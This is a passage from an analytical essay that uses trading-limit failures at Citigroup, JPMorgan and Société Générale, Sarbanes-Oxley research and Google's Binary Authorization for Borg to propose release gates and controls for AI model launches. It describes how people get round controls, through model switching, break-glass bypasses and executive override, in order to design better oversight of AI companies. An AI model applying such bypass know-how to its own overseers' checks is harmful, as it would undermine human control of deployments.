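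A rigid limit can block a trade that poses no danger. In one of the SEC's examples, a customer with a $1 million credit limit trades on five exchanges, and the broker sets a $200,000 limit for each exchange. If the customer tries to buy $300,000 of shares on one exchange, the software must block the order, even if the customer has no other orders. To avoid this, the broker needs a system that adds up the customer's orders across all five exchanges.

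An automatic block can help cause an accident. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move a large holding from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. A European exchange rejected both orders because each was above its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff saw that the purchase had been rejected, so they split it in two and sent the first part before the market closed, but they didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

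The exchange's limit worked as intended, and the original trade was legitimate. The problem arose when people under time pressure worked around the block without seeing the whole transaction. After the accident, Citigroup changed its software to keep orders within each exchange's limit, so staff no longer had to devise workarounds.

Removing a check can be risky too, even when it looks redundant. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control that caught duplicate orders. In May Citigroup's trading system began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The people monitoring the algorithm received no alert, because the control that would have triggered it was off.

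Citigroup's new limits would still allow some large errors. If the trader had typed one extra zero and tried to sell $580 million, the order would have been well below the $4 billion hard limit. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also stop large sales that clients wanted. Brokers therefore have a use for both hard limits, which stop orders that can't be right, and warnings, which flag orders that are merely odd. The warnings need to be rare enough that people read them, and someone other than the trader should review the overrides.

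### What an order has that a model lacks

The value of a share order is its price multiplied by the number of shares. Software can calculate it in microseconds, and two brokers with the same data will get the same answer. There is no comparable formula for the danger of an AI model, so people have to estimate it from tests and sometimes, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, partly from a staff survey.

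Even a simple automatic check can fail when data is missing. When the price feed failed at Citigroup, the soft block on the basket's total value could not calculate the total, and the trader could still continue. The next system rejected some orders because data was missing. A release gate should likewise stay closed if a test result is absent or unreadable.

Brokers also process so many orders that they soon find out if a limit is blocking good ones. A company that releases a few frontier models a year could keep a badly chosen limit for a long time without noticing. But it can spend much longer on each check than a broker, who has a fraction of a second to examine an order, because even a day is a small part of the months it took to build the model.

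Some parts of a release are as easy to check as the size of an order, such as whether a required test took place and whether a second person approved the result. The New York Stock Exchange had to fix a check of this kind after it failed to run the opening auctions for 2,824 securities in 2023, and more than 4,000 trades had to be cancelled. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure* reports that the exchange has since changed how its main platform confirms that an auction has happened and tightened its controls on overriding failed system checks.

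The accidents at Knight and Citigroup were also easier to prevent in one respect, because nobody at either firm wanted those trades. The Citigroup trader cancelled the sale within minutes of discovering it and would presumably have welcomed a hard block. By contrast, an executive whose launch is late knows what the release gate is stopping and may have the authority to change its limit.

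## Limits that gave way under pressure: JPMorgan and Société Générale

Unlike the trader at Citigroup, the traders at JPMorgan Chase and Société Générale meant to take the positions that a risk limit should have stopped. JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, after it replaced the risk model used for a limit that one of its units had exceeded. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in January 2008, after its control staff had repeatedly questioned one trader's deals and usually accepted his answers.

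### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its London portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The positions grew so large that rival traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in its 2013 report on the losses that the portfolio's face value had tripled in three months, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion.

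One of the unit's limits used value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan calculated it at the 95% level, so if the model is right, losses should exceed the VaR on only about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses on those days could be.

The unit's VaR limit was $95 million. In January 2012 the unit exceeded it by so much that the bank went over its overall limit of $125 million for four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The request they approved mentioned that a forthcoming model would lower the unit's VaR figure.

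On January 27 the new model cut the unit's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without making the portfolio any less risky.

The unit had legitimate reasons to want a new model. Its staff thought the old one overstated the risk, and new capital rules were coming. But the mathematician who built the replacement worked with the unit's traders and had never built a VaR model. A separate review group had to approve the new model. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish because of the breach, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook problems.

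The new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy figures from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large, so it halved every movement it measured. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave an increase of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force could not establish exactly how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake.

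### From breach to compliance

A hypothetical portfolio illustrates how halving the measured movements affects a limit. Suppose traders hold $10 billion of contracts whose daily gains and losses follow a bell curve. The 95% VaR is then 1.645 times the standard deviation, a measure of the typical daily movement.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily movements | 0.8% | 0.4% |
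| VaR | $132 million | $66 million |
| Limit | $95 million | $95 million |
| Result | $37 million over | $29 million to spare |
| Largest portfolio the limit allows | $7.2 billion | $14.4 billion |

Under the old model, the traders have to sell more than a quarter of the portfolio, but under the new one they can add 44% to it. If the old model was right, the larger portfolio has a VaR of $190 million, twice the limit, even though the bank's reports show full compliance.

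JPMorgan's traders kept adding to the portfolio. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. Managers could respond to a breach by cutting the position, raising the limit or granting an exception. Relaxing the bank-wide VaR limit required the chief executive and the chief risk officer, but the unit's own managers and risk staff controlled many of the lower-level limits. The unit exceeded its limit on the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in credit prices for months, while its staff argued that the measure was a poor one. In February, a risk model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk officer in the unit dismissed the estimate as "garbage," but it was within about $100 million of the actual loss.

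Outsiders had little chance to object. The bank's main regulator received reports of the VaR breaches but did not follow up on them. Investors learned of the model change on May 10, when JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the unit's average first-quarter VaR as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had previously reported. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* reports concern that the bank's disclosures had not adequately described its risks.

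In July, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the unit's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. The task force's final report was gentler with chief executive Jamie Dimon, concluding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told." Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the report an inside job and pointed to the task force's description of its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached."

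JPMorgan paid about $1 billion in penalties to American and British regulators, and its board halved Dimon's pay for 2012.

### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel worked on Société Générale's Delta One desk in Paris. His job was to trade turbo warrants, which let investors bet on a share or an index with borrowed money, and to hedge the bank's side of those bets. From 2005 he also made large bets of his own on whether prices would rise or fall. They reached €30 billion in 2007 and €49 billion in January 2008. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the last of them. His hidden profit of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion. A French court later convicted him of forgery and breach of trust, among other offenses.

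Kerviel's desk had a market risk limit of €125 million, but it applied to the desk's net position. Someone who bets €1 billion on a rise and €1 billion on a fall has a net position of zero. Kerviel recorded fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones, so his net position looked small. The desk had no limit on its gross position, which would have been the sum of the real and fictitious trades. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, criticized this in a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008).

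Société Générale's internal inspectors searched old emails for cases in which control staff had noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's report, lists 74 such alerts, nearly all from July 2006 onward. The inspectors found a direct link to the fraud in 39 cases, an indirect link in 25 and none in the other 10.

| What staff were checking | Alerts | What happened |
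|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | Staff blamed recurring recording problems, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Differences between trading results and accounts | 13 | Nobody verified Kerviel's explanations, even improbable ones, and managers did not react |
| Differences between trading-desk and back-office records | 10 | Staff neither verified what Kerviel told them nor informed their own managers |
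| Large changes in account balances | 7 | Staff only confirmed that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | Staff did not verify Kerviel's explanations |
| Deals between companies in the group | 5 | Staff accepted that someone had entered the wrong trading partner |
| Exposure to a single trading partner | 2 | The team responsible did not try to understand Kerviel's answer |
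| Settlement, fees and other records | 5 | Staff mostly settled for a correction or cancellation without proof |
| Capital required by regulators | 1 | This check exposed the fraud |

The inspectors knew what to look for, but seventy-four emails over a year and a half may not have stood out at a large bank. The inspectors give no comparable count for an honest trader, and the bank could not have made that comparison at the time either. The Commission bancaire found that the bank had no way of spotting that an unusual number of anomalies came from one person.

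In auditors' terms, the checks operated but were badly designed. The inspectors found only a few cases in which control staff had not followed their procedures. A typical procedure required staff to resolve a discrepancy, and Kerviel helped them do it by cancelling or correcting the trade. The procedures didn't require them to check whether his explanation was true or to inform a superior, even when the amounts were enormous.

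In October 2007 the desk went €10 million over its limit. The risk department emailed the desk and copied Kerviel's managers, and Kerviel replied to confirm the breach. His manager did not investigate the cause. The following month, the German derivatives exchange Eurex asked the bank about his trading, including purchases of nearly €1.2 billion of index contracts within two hours. To verify Kerviel's explanations, the compliance department forwarded them to his manager, who again did nothing.

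### How one alert survived

The alert that exposed Kerviel nearly went the same way. This is how it unfolded in January 2008:

1. On January 7, eight of his trades produced a very high estimate of what the bank could lose if one trading partner failed to pay. The risk department suspected an error.
2. The next day, an employee on the trading side asked him for an explanation. The employee later admitted to not having understood his reply.
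3. On January 9 he cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared from the daily report, and the risk department considered the matter closed.
4. On January 15, accountants working out the bank's regulatory capital found the same eight trades. They were using data sent the day before he cancelled them.
5. For three days the accountants sent emails, held a meeting and rejected explanations they couldn't follow. Kerviel named a different trading partner and supplied a forged document.
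6. On January 19 the bank contacted the supposed trading partner and discovered that the trade did not exist.

Kerviel couldn't remove the trades from data the accountants already had, and someone finally asked a person other than Kerviel about them. The bank could have done that on January 8. Kerviel was building the €49 billion position throughout this period, so a rule freezing his trading until an outsider confirmed the trades might have prevented much of the loss.

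### The profitable desk and the people who checked it

Kerviel reported trading earnings of €43 million for 2007, up from €7 million the year before. That was 59% of his immediate team's earnings. He attributed €25 million of it to trading with the bank's own money, but the inspectors later calculated that his authorized trading of that kind could explain only about €3 million. Société Générale concedes that earnings this large should have alerted his managers, yet none of them examined his activity in detail.

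The support staff had less time to ask questions. Delta One's trading volume doubled in 2007, and its trading staff had grown from four to 23 in two years. The middle office, which records trades and performs the first checks on them, was chronically short of staff. The Commission bancaire found that the bank had hired more control staff, but mainly for activities it considered more complex and risky than the turbo business, which looked safe.

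The bank formally segregated duties by having trading assistants report to the middle office, but according to the regulator, the assistants were not independent of the traders they served. Traders on the desk could also create, change and delete transactions in the system themselves. The bank had a project to stop this, but it was not due to reach Delta One until 2008. Internal auditors had already identified some of these weaknesses, but the bank had been slow to fix them because it underestimated the danger.

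For two and a half months in early 2007, Kerviel had no direct manager. In March he approved the earnings of his own main trading account. He was also reluctant to take vacations, which banks require partly so that a colleague has to look after the absent trader's positions. A senior manager formally raised this four times but accepted his reasons for staying.

Kerviel has always insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, but the bank's inspectors concluded that they knew neither his methods nor the size of his positions. Mediapart describes a later report whose writer found the superiors' ignorance hard to believe, given the growing number of alerts in 2007. If the superiors did know, more alerts would have made little difference, because many of the alerts went to them.

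The two banks needed different fixes. Exceeding JPMorgan's VaR limit required a decision from the chief executive. A hard block tied to that limit might have stopped the portfolio's growth in mid-January. But after January 27, the same block would have used the new figure of $66 million and let the traders continue. Société Générale could have tied a hard block to its limit on net positions and still missed the fraud. It needed a limit that measured the right thing, and staff who could stop a trader's deals while they checked his answers.

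### Repairs, and whether they worked

The Commission bancaire reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million, less than a thousandth of the loss. Revue Banque points out that the regulator punished the bank for weak internal controls and did not rule on the fraud. In 2016 an appeals court reduced the damages Kerviel owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

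*Reports highlight SG weaknesses* lists early remedies, including limits on the total face value of positions and tighter confirmation of trades. Société Générale (2012) reports that it spent €180 million on the repairs between 2008 and 2011 and involved more than 200 employees. In November 2008 it set up a Product Control Group to calculate traders' results independently. This addressed one of the main faults, that Kerviel had been able to influence the figures his managers saw.

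In January 2013, regulators ordered JPMorgan to improve its risk management, including how it approved models. The bank had already replaced the unit's leaders and taken back pay from several people responsible. beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* summarizes a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who wanted the Fed to learn from its supervision of the unit.

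Evidence that any of this worked is weak. Spending and headcount measure effort rather than results, and several years without a large loss don't prove much because such losses are rare. A bank with a 5% chance of one each year would have a 54% chance of avoiding another for 12 years (0.95¹²) even if it changed nothing. The regulator's successor, the ACPR, fined Société Générale €5 million in 2017 (*Société Générale, Procédure no 2016-07*), but it lists the case under internal control and money laundering, so the fine doesn't settle whether the trading controls had improved.

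A bank could get better evidence by testing its staff. An inspector might enter a suspicious trade, answer the first query with a plausible excuse, and see whether anyone calls the supposed trading partner.

### When a limit should change

Some limits should be changed. Société Générale's limit on net positions was a bad measure of risk, and the bank was right to add a limit on the face value of positions. JPMorgan's old VaR model may have overstated the risk. An AI company can likewise discover that a test no longer measures the danger it was designed for.

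People look hardest for mistakes in a rule when it stops them from doing something. Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 standard and OpenAI's narrow reading of its own clause both came when they were convenient for the company. Both companies gave reasons, as did JPMorgan. The convenient timing makes an honest error in the company's favor more likely to go uncorrected, though it doesn't prove that the reasons were false.

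A bank can get under a risk limit by switching models without anyone cheating. Suppose a portfolio's true value at risk (VaR) is $100 million, the limit is $95 million, and the bank could defensibly use any of five models. Each model is right on average, with a typical error of $20 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is a 92% chance that at least one model gives a figure below the limit. A manager who keeps trying models until one complies will probably find one, and the experts involved can defend it in good faith.

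At JPMorgan, a separate group reviewed the model, but the reviewers knew that resolving a breach depended on their decision, and they approved the model despite having seen problems with the way it ran. At Société Générale, the trading assistants had a separate reporting line but were still not independent. Approval is a stronger safeguard if the reviewers' pay and promotion don't depend on the unit whose model they review, and if the old model stays in use until any known flaw in the new one is fixed.

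Delaying a looser rule removes much of the reason to change it in a hurry. A bank might apply a stricter limit immediately but wait 90 days before applying a looser one. In January 2012, JPMorgan's unit would then have had to shrink the portfolio or keep asking Dimon for exceptions. A request for an exception at least shows that the unit is over its limit, whereas a model change removes the breach from the daily report. If the old measure really is wrong, traders may have to sell good positions unnecessarily during the delay. A temporary exception with a named approver and an end date can prevent that.

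Parallel running means calculating the old and new measures side by side for a time, with the stricter one still binding. JPMorgan would have seen $132 million next to $66 million and had to explain the difference before anyone relied on the lower number, which would have given it a good reason to check the formulas.

An AI company has no daily risk figure to compare, but it can assess the same model under the old and new wording of a threshold and publish both results. Readers would then know whether the model passed because it was safer or because the wording had changed. If the company can no longer run an old test, or the test has become too easy to be useful, it could ask the outside reviewer of the change to confirm this problem before the new wording applies to a model awaiting release.

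## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the evidence on management override

The traders at JPMorgan and Société Générale had bosses who could have stopped them, but at WorldCom, an American phone company, the chief financial officer broke the rules himself. In 2001 and early 2002, Scott Sullivan had his staff record the fees WorldCom paid to use other companies' lines as investments, which kept most of the cost out of that year's results. Some of the accountants objected but made the entries anyway. WorldCom had accounting policies and an outside auditor, but it was the company's internal auditors who eventually found the first $3.8 billion in false entries.

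WorldCom collapsed soon after the energy company Enron, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. American companies had followed written accounting rules for decades, but the Act made particular people accountable for the controls behind the accounts. Researchers have since had more than 20 years to study the results.

### What the Act added to written policy

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7241*, they must also tell the auditors about any fraud involving management, even if the amount is too small to matter to investors.

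Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*.

Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth and the first chief executive charged under the Act. All five of HealthSouth's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty in the fraud, but Scrushy said they had kept it from him.

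Section 404 concerns the controls themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes the section's two parts in its review *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Under 404(a), management assesses each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Under 404(b), an outside auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion. If either finds a "material weakness," meaning a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts would go unnoticed, management can't call the controls effective. The Act also created a board to inspect the auditors.

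Section 806 protects employees of listed companies who provide evidence of fraud. An employee fired for reporting it can seek reinstatement and back pay. Another section requires the board's audit committee to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, so an accountant in Sullivan's department could now reach the directors without going through him.

### How auditors test changes to software

Most accounting now runs on software, so auditors have to examine who can change it, even though the Act doesn't mention programmers. Suppose a company's payment system refuses any invoice that doesn't match an order. An auditor can submit one bad invoice and watch the system reject it. A single test can be enough because software treats identical invoices the same way. A clerk might check invoices carefully one day and approve them without checking on another, so an auditor might examine 25 or more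 examples of a clerk's daily check.

The single test is good only for as long as the program stays the same. Companies therefore usually forbid developers to put their own code into production, the live system that handles real transactions. This is segregation of duties applied to software. An auditor typically tests it in four steps:

1. Take a list of all changes from the live system itself, because the company's list of approved changes would leave out the unapproved ones.
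2. Pick a sample and look for a request, test results and an approval dated before the change went live.
3. Check that the person who installed each change was not the person who wrote it.
4. List everyone whose account could install code, including people who have never done so.

xAI would have benefited from the fourth step in February 2025. After one employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, a list of accounts with the same power might have revealed the route that somebody used in May.

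An automated control is more consistent than a manual one, but it repeats any mistake built into it every time it runs. Evidence on whether automated controls reduce losses more than manual ones is thin. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) compares losses at organizations with and without various controls. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median fraud loss in the ACFE's 2026 data was 53% smaller at organizations that proactively monitored their data, which is mostly done with software. It was 55% smaller where managers reviewed the work and 50% smaller at organizations with a formal code of conduct.

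A code of conduct is only a document, so it is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud on its own. Well-run organizations probably have codes, reviews and monitoring all at once, which makes each control appear to have the effect of all of them combined. A company therefore can't use these figures to decide whether to spend its money on software or on supervisors.

### Who reports a weakness before it does damage

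A company that finds a serious error in its published accounts must issue a correction, called a restatement. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, used restatements to check section 404 reports. They studied companies whose errors stemmed from weak controls, so the weaknesses must have existed while the accounts were wrong. Only a minority of these companies had reported any weakness at the time, and that share fell over the years. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report one.

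In a later study with Biyu Wu, the same researchers looked at 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). The American Accounting Association reports that companies that had disclosed weaknesses were more likely to be penalized. One explanation is that executives who have admitted to weak controls can't later claim they didn't know about them. The companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems.

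Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic under its old promise to pause. When a rule penalizes people more reliably for admitting a weakness than for having one, they have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Outside auditors do somewhat better, but not well. GAO summarizes a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. In 34% of cases, the auditor had given an adverse opinion on the controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and changed its opinion only after the problem was public. In GAO's own sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, management described the controls as ineffective in 93. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that weak controls are much easier to recognize once they have failed. Calvin (2017), a doctoral thesis, cites earlier research suggesting that auditors miss most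 material weaknesses.

All of these studies start with failures, which makes auditors look worse than they are. If an auditor finds a weakness in March and the company fixes it in April, there may never be a restatement, and the company won't appear in the sample. The studies show how often the warnings were missing when companies needed them, but not how many errors audits prevented.

### Weak controls and later fraud

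Most restatements correct honest mistakes. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017), Donelson, Ege and McInnis tested whether weak controls are also associated with fraud by top managers. The link was uncertain because top managers can override strong controls as well as weak ones. The researchers compared auditors' opinions on companies' controls from 2004 to 2007 with the frauds that came to light within three years.

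Fraud was revealed about 80% to 90% more often at companies with material weaknesses than at companies in general, according to the American Accounting Association (2017). Of the 127 frauds in the study, 36 followed an auditor's report of a material weakness and 91 did not.

A weakness report is useful to an investor, but it is an unreliable warning of fraud. If auditors had reported weaknesses at 150 of 1,000 companies, and 10 of the 1,000 turned out to have committed fraud, then with proportions like those in the study, about three of the 10 would be among the 150. The other 147 companies with reported weaknesses would have no known fraud, and the other seven frauds would be at companies where auditors had reported no weakness.

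Process-level controls cover one task, such as approving invoices, while entity-wide controls, such as the audit committee's supervision of management, cover the whole company. Donelson and colleagues found that only weaknesses in entity-wide controls were associated with more fraud. That makes sense if the culprit is a chief financial officer, who can order a subordinate to approve an invoice but can't as easily order the audit committee to stop asking questions.

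The study shows an association, and companies that are careless about controls may also be careless about hiding fraud, in which case weak controls would partly predict getting caught. A release gate is a process-level control, so if the finding carries over to AI companies, improving the gate would do less to restrain a chief executive than a board that is able and willing to object.

### Missing controls and overridden ones

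ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers frauds by people at every rank. Fraud examiners described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 and named the main weakness behind each. In 33% of cases the organization lacked the necessary controls, in 19% someone overrode an existing control, and in 18% managers failed to review the work.

ACFE's 19% counts overrides by anyone, not only by management, and the figure is 19% or 20% for employees, managers and executives. Executives can also avoid a control without overriding it. If a chief executive never lets the company install a control, the examiner may record it as missing. In another 20% of frauds by owners and executives, examiners blamed "poor tone at the top", which may describe much the same behavior as override. The share of fraud due to management override could therefore be well above or below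 19%.

Rank makes a much bigger difference to the damage.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Executives have access to more money, so their frauds would probably be larger even if controls bound everyone equally. The time until detection is stronger evidence that controls bind executives less, since their frauds lasted almost three times as long as those of ordinary employees. The cases come from examiners who chose to respond, and they include only discovered frauds. The data therefore omit executives who override a control and are never caught, so the real gap may be wider.

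Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. These figures suggest that employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds. This is the best argument in the data for protecting whistleblowers, although it doesn't show how many of those employees relied on legal protection.

### Why auditors expect override everywhere

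American auditing standards treat management override as a risk at every company, including those with honest managers and excellent controls, because an auditor can't rule it out by testing the controls. Most transactions may pass through two approvals and a locked-down payment system, and every sample may show that these controls worked, but the chief financial officer can still change the totals afterwards with a few accounting entries.

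Auditors therefore look for override directly. They examine journal entries (manual adjustments to the books), especially those made at the end of a quarter, in round numbers, with little explanation, or from an account that doesn't normally make them. This check is meant to find entries like Sullivan's at WorldCom. Auditors also review management's estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and compare last year's estimates with what happened to see whether the errors all favored the company. Finally, they ask whether large, unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose.

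An auditor of AI releases could look in similar places. The equivalent of manual entries would be changes to the gate's conditions or to the list of approved models, especially in the days before a launch. The equivalent of estimates would be judgments that a model is below a capability threshold. If a company repeatedly judges its models to be just below the threshold and later evidence keeps showing that they were above it, the pattern is informative even if each judgment was defensible. Anthropic's August report, which METR found had understated how much the company's research had accelerated, would belong in a record of such judgments. The equivalent of unusual transactions would be exceptions, including any use of break-glass access.

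### The cost of an outside opinion

The most common objection to section 404(b) is its cost, especially for small companies. GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies that outgrew their exemption rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. A biotechnology company expected its fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs. At one larger company, the hours auditors spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. A member of its audit committee blamed the inspectors' growing demands, but the inspectors say the standard hasn't changed since 2007.

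Congress has exempted from Section 404(b) companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, as well as many younger companies for up to five years. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved a total of $388 million from 2007 to 2014. It compares the rise in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies, a method outlined in *Section 404b auditor attestation real costs* (2018).

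They weigh these savings against $719 million in lower operating performance, because companies left weak controls unrepaired, and a delayed fall of $935 million in market value, because companies failed to disclose them. The fall in market value is not a loss in the same sense, because the shares would have fallen anyway and the delay mostly hurt people who bought them at too high a price in the meantime. But the lost performance alone is nearly twice the savings. Both costs depend on estimating which companies hid weak controls, since those companies can't be counted directly.

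Restatement rates give less support for requiring an auditor's opinion. The SEC found that from 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of small companies exempt from the requirement made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies subject to it. The rate was 4% for emerging growth companies, which are also exempt but younger. The small companies' low rate could mean that their accounts were good, or that nobody looked hard enough to find the errors.

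In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, writes that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their controls, 58% of those that need one now. New listings would be exempt for five years, whatever their size. One of Georgiev's examples is GE Vernova, an energy equipment company with $144 billion of publicly held shares, which already obtains the opinion and could stop doing so.

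The proposal would also cover AI companies. In Thomson Reuters' *SEC proposes expanding Sarbanes-Oxley auditor attestation exemptions*, the accountant Ro Sokhi names OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX among those that would benefit. Under the existing rules, they would generally need an auditor's opinion by their second annual report. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not claim emerging growth company status, so the current five-year exemption would not help it. The auditor's fee would matter little to a company of that size.

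Even without the wider exemption, the auditor's opinion would cover only controls over financial reporting, so an AI company with no release gate could still pass. The executives' certification covers slightly more. Once Anthropic is listed, Amodei will have to certify that, as far as he knows, its periodic reports contain no material falsehood. That includes any description of the company's safety controls that matters to investors.

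### Executives and the gate they own

A release gate with good change controls would stop an engineer from releasing a model alone, just as the rule against installing one's own code stops a developer from altering the payment system. But a chief executive who wants the gate open can tell the head of infrastructure to change a condition, and the head of infrastructure may comply for the same reasons the accountants at WorldCom did.

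The gate still makes override harder, because the chief executive has to order somebody else to make the change, and the system can record it. Whether that is enough to stop a determined executive depends on who else is involved. The gate might require a second key held by somebody the executive can't dismiss. Or the record might go to people who can act on it, such as independent directors or the outside auditors that several AI companies agreed to hire under the 2026 White House accord.

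A second key can fail as a safeguard if its holder colludes with the first keyholder. In ACFE's data, 49% of frauds involved two or more people, and the median loss was $324,000 with three or more culprits, compared with $55,000 for one. Bigger schemes may need more people, so the extra culprits don't necessarily cause the extra loss.

Detecting a problem afterwards works better for accounts than for AI models. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives the example of a company whose inventory tags fail to prevent theft. If staff count the stock properly before the company publishes its accounts, the tags' failure need not be a material weakness, because the accounts will be right even though the stolen goods are gone. A log that reveals an unauthorized release likewise cannot undo it, so its main value is in deterring such releases, which requires a penalty.

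Sarbanes-Oxley's penalties depend on a signed statement that can be proven false in court. An executive who signed "the remaining risk is acceptable" would be hard to penalize, because they could sincerely believe it and be wrong. Before each release, an executive could instead sign narrower statements: that the required tests ran on this exact model, that the executive read the testers' objections, and that nobody changed or bypassed the gate. A log outside the executive's control could show that the last statement was false, so lying about it would be risky. A refusal to sign would also alert the board to a possible problem before the launch.

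## How a technical gate for model releases would work

A release gate for AI models could copy much of Binary Authorization for Borg, a check Google already uses to block programs that lack the right approvals. Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on Borg, which assigns programs to machines. When an engineer submits a new program, Borg normally checks that a colleague reviewed the code and that Google's own build system produced the file. If either check fails, the program won't start, even if the engineer has permission to run that service.

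### How Google checks its own engineers

Google (2019) presented the check as a defense against employees who misuse their access and outsiders who steal an employee's login. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a process with four steps:

1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program. It signs a certificate that lists the source code and gives the program's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash.
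3. The program goes to Borg in a container, a sealed bundle with everything it needs to run, together with its settings.
4. Borg compares the program and settings with the policy for that service. If they comply, Borg starts the program and gives it the credentials it needs to request data from other services.

The team that runs a service writes its policy, but any change to the policy or the settings needs a review, just like a change to the code. A similar rule at xAI would have covered Grok's system prompt.

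The check has two modes. Deploy-time enforcement blocks a program from starting if it doesn't meet its policy. Continuous validation looks at least once a day for running programs that no longer meet their policy and alerts the teams responsible.

Google also has break-glass access. During an outage, a developer can add an emergency flag and run code that nobody has reviewed, but has to give a reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code, then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google sells a version of the check to other companies, and Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that a customer's engineers can bypass it by adding a label to the deployment. The bypass appears in an audit log, which the customer can connect to an alert. Without an alert, the customer has to read the log to find out about the bypass.

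Some services at Google can opt out of the hard block with a good reason, and those that don't handle sensitive data may turn off the check entirely. Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit the rapid trial and error of machine-learning development, where it uses other controls. An AI company would face the same difficulty, because its researchers run many unfinished models.

Google's financial systems must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and staff used to verify parts of this by hand. Google reports that automating many of those checks let the compliance team cover more services. It gives no figures, so it's hard to say how much the check has reduced insider abuse.

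Google Cloud says Google first ran the check in a trial mode that reported problems without blocking anything. Staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, and Google now usually starts new projects with blocking turned on.

### A common format for the evidence

Google turned the main ideas into a public standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which companies can adopt one level at a time. According to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*, Google introduced it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now maintains it.

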